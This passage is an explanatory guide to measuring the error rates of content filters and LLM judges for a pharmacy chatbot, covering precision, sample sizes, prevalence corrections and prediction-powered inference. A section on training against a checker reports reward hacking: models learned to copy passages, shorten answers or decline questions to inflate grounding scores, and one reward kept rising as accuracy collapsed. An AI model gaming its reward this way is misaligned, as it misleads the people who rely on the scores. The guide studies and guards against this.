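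Fixed items can't reveal that customers have started asking different questions. When Sharma and colleagues raised the share of angry customers to 80 percent, both versions of the small encoder Laya lost accuracy because they kept giving anger a low probability. The pharmacists should therefore label a random sample of new answers every month, including answers that the filter let through. Even if a sample of 300 unflagged answers contains no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

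### Blocking single answers

Imagine that 1 percent of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, and that the tests have given the filter's two main error rates. Its sensitivity, the share of dangerous answers that it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of harmless answers that it lets through, is 0.95. For every 10,000 answers, this means:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
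| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are right despite the specificity of 0.95, because harmless answers outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1. On a test set with equal numbers of both, 95 percent of the alarms would be right.

Catching every dangerous answer (a sensitivity of 1) would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17 percent, whereas a specificity of 0.99 would raise it to 48 percent. The filter's overall accuracy is 94.95 percent, compared with 99 percent for blocking nothing, so choosing by accuracy would mean having no filter.

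The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that companies should report precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). A single accuracy figure would not show whether a company removes too much, which restricts freedom of expression, or too little, which leaves illegal content online.

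Even with 15 percent precision, the filter may be worth having. It blocks 5.5 harmless answers for each dangerous one, which is clearly worthwhile to prevent serious injuries but probably not to prevent answers that are merely impolite.

### How many labels the test needs

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give a formula by Buderer for a 95 percent confidence interval:

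items needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (margin² × prevalence)

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 within a margin of 5 percentage points, the pharmacists need about 138 dangerous answers. At a prevalence of 1 percent, they would have to label about 13,800 random answers to find that many, which would take one pharmacist 77 hours at 20 seconds per answer. Researchers often skip this calculation. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a review of 40 studies of diagnostic accuracy in ophthalmology, only one of which reported calculating its sample size in advance.

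Stratified sampling can reduce the work. The pharmacy divides the answers into groups by score, samples some groups more heavily, and weights the results to match normal traffic. Wei and colleagues recommend this method for estimating recall and tested it in simulations. To estimate an overall rate, the best number of labels for each group is proportional to

group's share of all items × √(p × (1 − p))

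where p is the expected rate within the group. *AB/BA analysis* applied this rule, called Neyman allocation, to false alarms in software that listens for a spoken keyword. *AB/BA analysis* (2022) estimated that it would need about 24 percent fewer labels.

The saving depends on where the filter's misses are. If the pharmacy only separates flagged from unflagged answers, even the best allocation needs about 13,600 labels, because ten dangerous answers are scattered among 9,415 unflagged ones. If nine of those ten are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged answers, treating those 1,000 as a third group reduces the number of labels needed to about 5,500. This figure is approximate, since the pharmacists would probably find no dangerous answers in the lowest-scoring group. If the misses have very low scores, grouping by score doesn't help, but grouping by a different model's scores might.

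### Estimating how common a property is

The pharmacy may also want to know how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Counting alarms would give 5.85 percent, almost six times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction, long used for imperfect medical tests, removes this error if the sensitivity and specificity are known:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

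Here this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or exactly 1 percent.

When the property is rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. The pharmacy's corrected rate would be 2.2 percent if it had estimated the specificity at 0.96, and negative if it had estimated it at 0.94. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers raise similar points, sets negative rates to zero. The paper's specificity of 0.968 comes from only 94 examples, so the true value could easily lie between 0.91 and 0.99. The pharmacy would need about 1,800 labelled harmless answers to measure a specificity of 0.95 to within 1 point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals that account for this uncertainty, and a way to choose which items to label so that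 the intervals are narrower.

The correction also fails when a classifier detects too little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that monitors AI agents carrying out transactions and detects only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge reported defects in 10 percent of cases, the true rate could be from 29 to 56 percent. The judge in the paper raised no alarms in one batch, and the paper points out that no correction can recover the true rate from that result.

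Error rates measured on one chatbot may not apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0.85 for the pharmacy's filter and 0 for a classifier that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Fiedler found a case in which using the same error rates for both models gave a confident estimate that the worse model was better. To compare two versions of its chatbot, the pharmacy therefore needs labelled answers from both.

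The same problem affects trends over time. If the share of flagged answers rises from 5.85 to 7 percent, the rate of dangerous advice may have risen to 2.4 percent, or the filter's specificity may have fallen to 93.8 percent. Determining which happened requires new labels.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't require sensitivity and specificity. Experts label a random sample, and the pharmacy subtracts the classifier's average error in that sample from the share it flags in all traffic:

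prevalence = share flagged in all traffic − (share flagged in sample − share dangerous in sample)

For example, the pharmacists might find 20 dangerous answers in a sample of 2,000, while the filter flags 117. The filter overcounts by 97 answers, or 4.85 percentage points. Subtracting that error from the filter's rate of 5.85 percent gives 1 percent.

But the 2,000 labels alone also give an estimate of 1 percent, so the method is only useful if it makes that estimate more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table uses them to calculate approximate 95 percent margins, in percentage points, for the pharmacy's filter, assuming 2,000 random labels and a very large number of unlabelled answers.

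| Method | If 1% of answers are dangerous | If 30% are |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±0.44 | ±2.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.13 | ±1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.96 | ±1.1 |
| PPI++ | ±0.41 | ±1.1 |

When 30 percent of answers are dangerous, all three corrections improve on the labels alone. At 1 percent, both the Rogan–Gladen correction and ordinary prediction-powered inference are much worse than the labels alone, because the filter's many false alarms add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) gives the classifier's predictions less weight when they are poor, which avoids this problem but improves little on the labels alone here. Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples like these. The Rogan–Gladen correction can still be useful if the labelled sample contains a higher share of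 dangerous answers than normal traffic, as long as the filter's error rates are the same in both.

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the same traffic. If the pharmacists label only answers that customers complained about, the estimated error may be wrong for the rest. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the predictions must also be independent of the labels. If the pharmacy used the same 2,000 labels to choose its threshold, the filter would probably look more accurate on them than it is. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for deciding how many labels to collect.

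### Filtering and rewarding a model's outputs

When the pharmacy blocks the flagged answers, ten dangerous ones remain among 9,415. The filter missed all ten, so running it again would find none of them. The pharmacy can estimate the remaining danger only from new labels on the answers customers receive. If the software has the chatbot rewrite each blocked answer until one passes, the rewritten answers also need labels, because the filter's error rates on first drafts may not apply to them.

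The problem can get worse when developers train a model to get high scores. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a summarisation model when an NLI classifier found that the news article entailed its summary. The share of summaries that the classifier accepted rose from 64 to 95 percent. The share accepted by human raters, who had to reject a summary for even a slight unsupported detail, rose from 27 to 57 percent. The raters also judged more of the summaries to be concise and to cover the important points, so the training improved the summaries.

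But the same figures suggest that the classifier became less useful as a test. It must have accepted at least half of the summaries that the raters rejected before training, and at least 88 percent of those they rejected after it. Both percentages are rough because the raters saw only 100 articles per model. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a person's correct job title missing from the article, and the classifier usually accepted them. The smallest model in the study also learned to write summaries about half as long as the reference summaries, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

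Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found a more severe case. They trained language models to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded them for the share of sentences that a grounding checker considered supported. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset:

| Training | Sentences accepted by checker (%) | Text copied from passages (%) | Words per answer | Questions declined (%) | Expected short answers included (%) |
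|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| Reward and a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so the model learned to copy a sentence or two and stop. The penalties reduced this but led to other problems, such as the model declining most questions when it was penalized for copying. Anyone who looked only at the checker's score would have concluded that all three kinds of training had worked.

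Pham and colleagues then changed the reward to count only sentences that the model wrote itself, that added something to the question, and that the passages supported. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38 percent, as measured by a judge not used in training. Human annotators confirmed an improvement for one model, whose unsupported sentences fell from 33.2 to 24.8 percent.

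Training on an entailment score doesn't always go wrong. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) used an NLI reward for medical reasoning and checked for three known shortcuts. Overlap between the model's sentences and the evidence rose only from 0.31 to 0.34 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the model didn't become vaguer or repeat the expected answer in its searches. These results are reassuring about the three shortcuts but can't rule out others.

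Developers who train on a score should have people rate new outputs throughout training, and use a second checker that isn't part of the reward. They should also track length, copying and refusals, and stop training if the reward rises while the human ratings don't. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy on reasoning problems collapsed late in training while its reward, based on the model's evaluation of its own answers, kept rising. Even a few trustworthy labels can make a large difference, since including correct answers for 1 percent of the problems prevented the collapse.

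### Escalation and shared errors

Many pipelines send uncertain cases to a larger model or a person. Sharma and colleagues tested this on phishing emails by passing the least confident third of Laya's answers to the more accurate Jev, which closed half the accuracy gap between them. This saved less money than one might expect because each request contained several questions, and nearly every request had at least one uncertain answer. Escalation also can't correct confident errors. In the hate speech tests, about a third of Jev's most confident classifications were wrong.

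The pharmacy could instead send every flagged answer to a second model and block it only if both models flag it. If the second model has the same error rates as the first, the result depends on how often they make the same mistakes:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Dangerous answers blocked (of 100) | Harmless answers blocked (of 9,900) | Blocked answers that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
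| 0 (independent) | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| 1 (identical) | 90 | 495 | 15% |

A developer who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 25 false alarms and could easily get ten times as many. Models trained on similar data are likely to share errors, and several of Protect AI's scanners use the same model. The pharmacy should therefore test the second model on answers that the first has flagged, rather than on a general sample. It should also label some answers that the first model lets through, because the second model never receives them.

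### Choosing between a zero-shot score and a trained classifier

The main advantage of a zero-shot score is that it needs no labelled examples. For a high-stakes filter, this advantage mostly disappears, because the pharmacy needs at least 138 dangerous examples just to measure the filter's sensitivity well. It could collect some more and train a classifier, as long as it uses different examples for training and testing. On HateXplain, a trained DeBERTa overtook Jev at somewhere between 100 and 250 labelled posts.

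A few dozen labels can be enough if the property is common, the texts are similar to one another, and the labels follow a local rule that the hypothesis can't express, such as which complaints belong to a company's Leeds office. The developer can also train an existing entailment model further, which usually needs fewer labels than starting from scratch. Burnham and colleagues built their political models partly for this purpose.

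Labelling a few dozen random answers is nearly useless when the property is rare. If 1 percent of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 50 will contain none 61 percent of the time. The pharmacy would have to search for dangerous answers or write them, and the classifier might then learn what is peculiar to those examples, as in Fomin's study. A zero-shot score can help the pharmacists search by ranking unlabelled answers for them to read, even if it isn't good enough to block answers.

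Low-stakes uses don't need the full procedure. If a library sorts visitors' suggestions into topics so that staff can read similar ones together, a wrong topic wastes a few seconds of someone's time, and the staff will notice it. One person could label 200 suggestions in about an hour, which is enough to measure an accuracy of 80 percent to within 6 points. They could also try two or three wordings of each topic. Expert panels would take weeks, which is more time than the errors would waste.

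The library would have to test again if it began to use the scores differently. If it deleted suggestions automatically, nobody would see the ones deleted by mistake. Errors that were harmless in sorting could also produce a false trend if the library used the scores to report to the council that complaints about noise had doubled.
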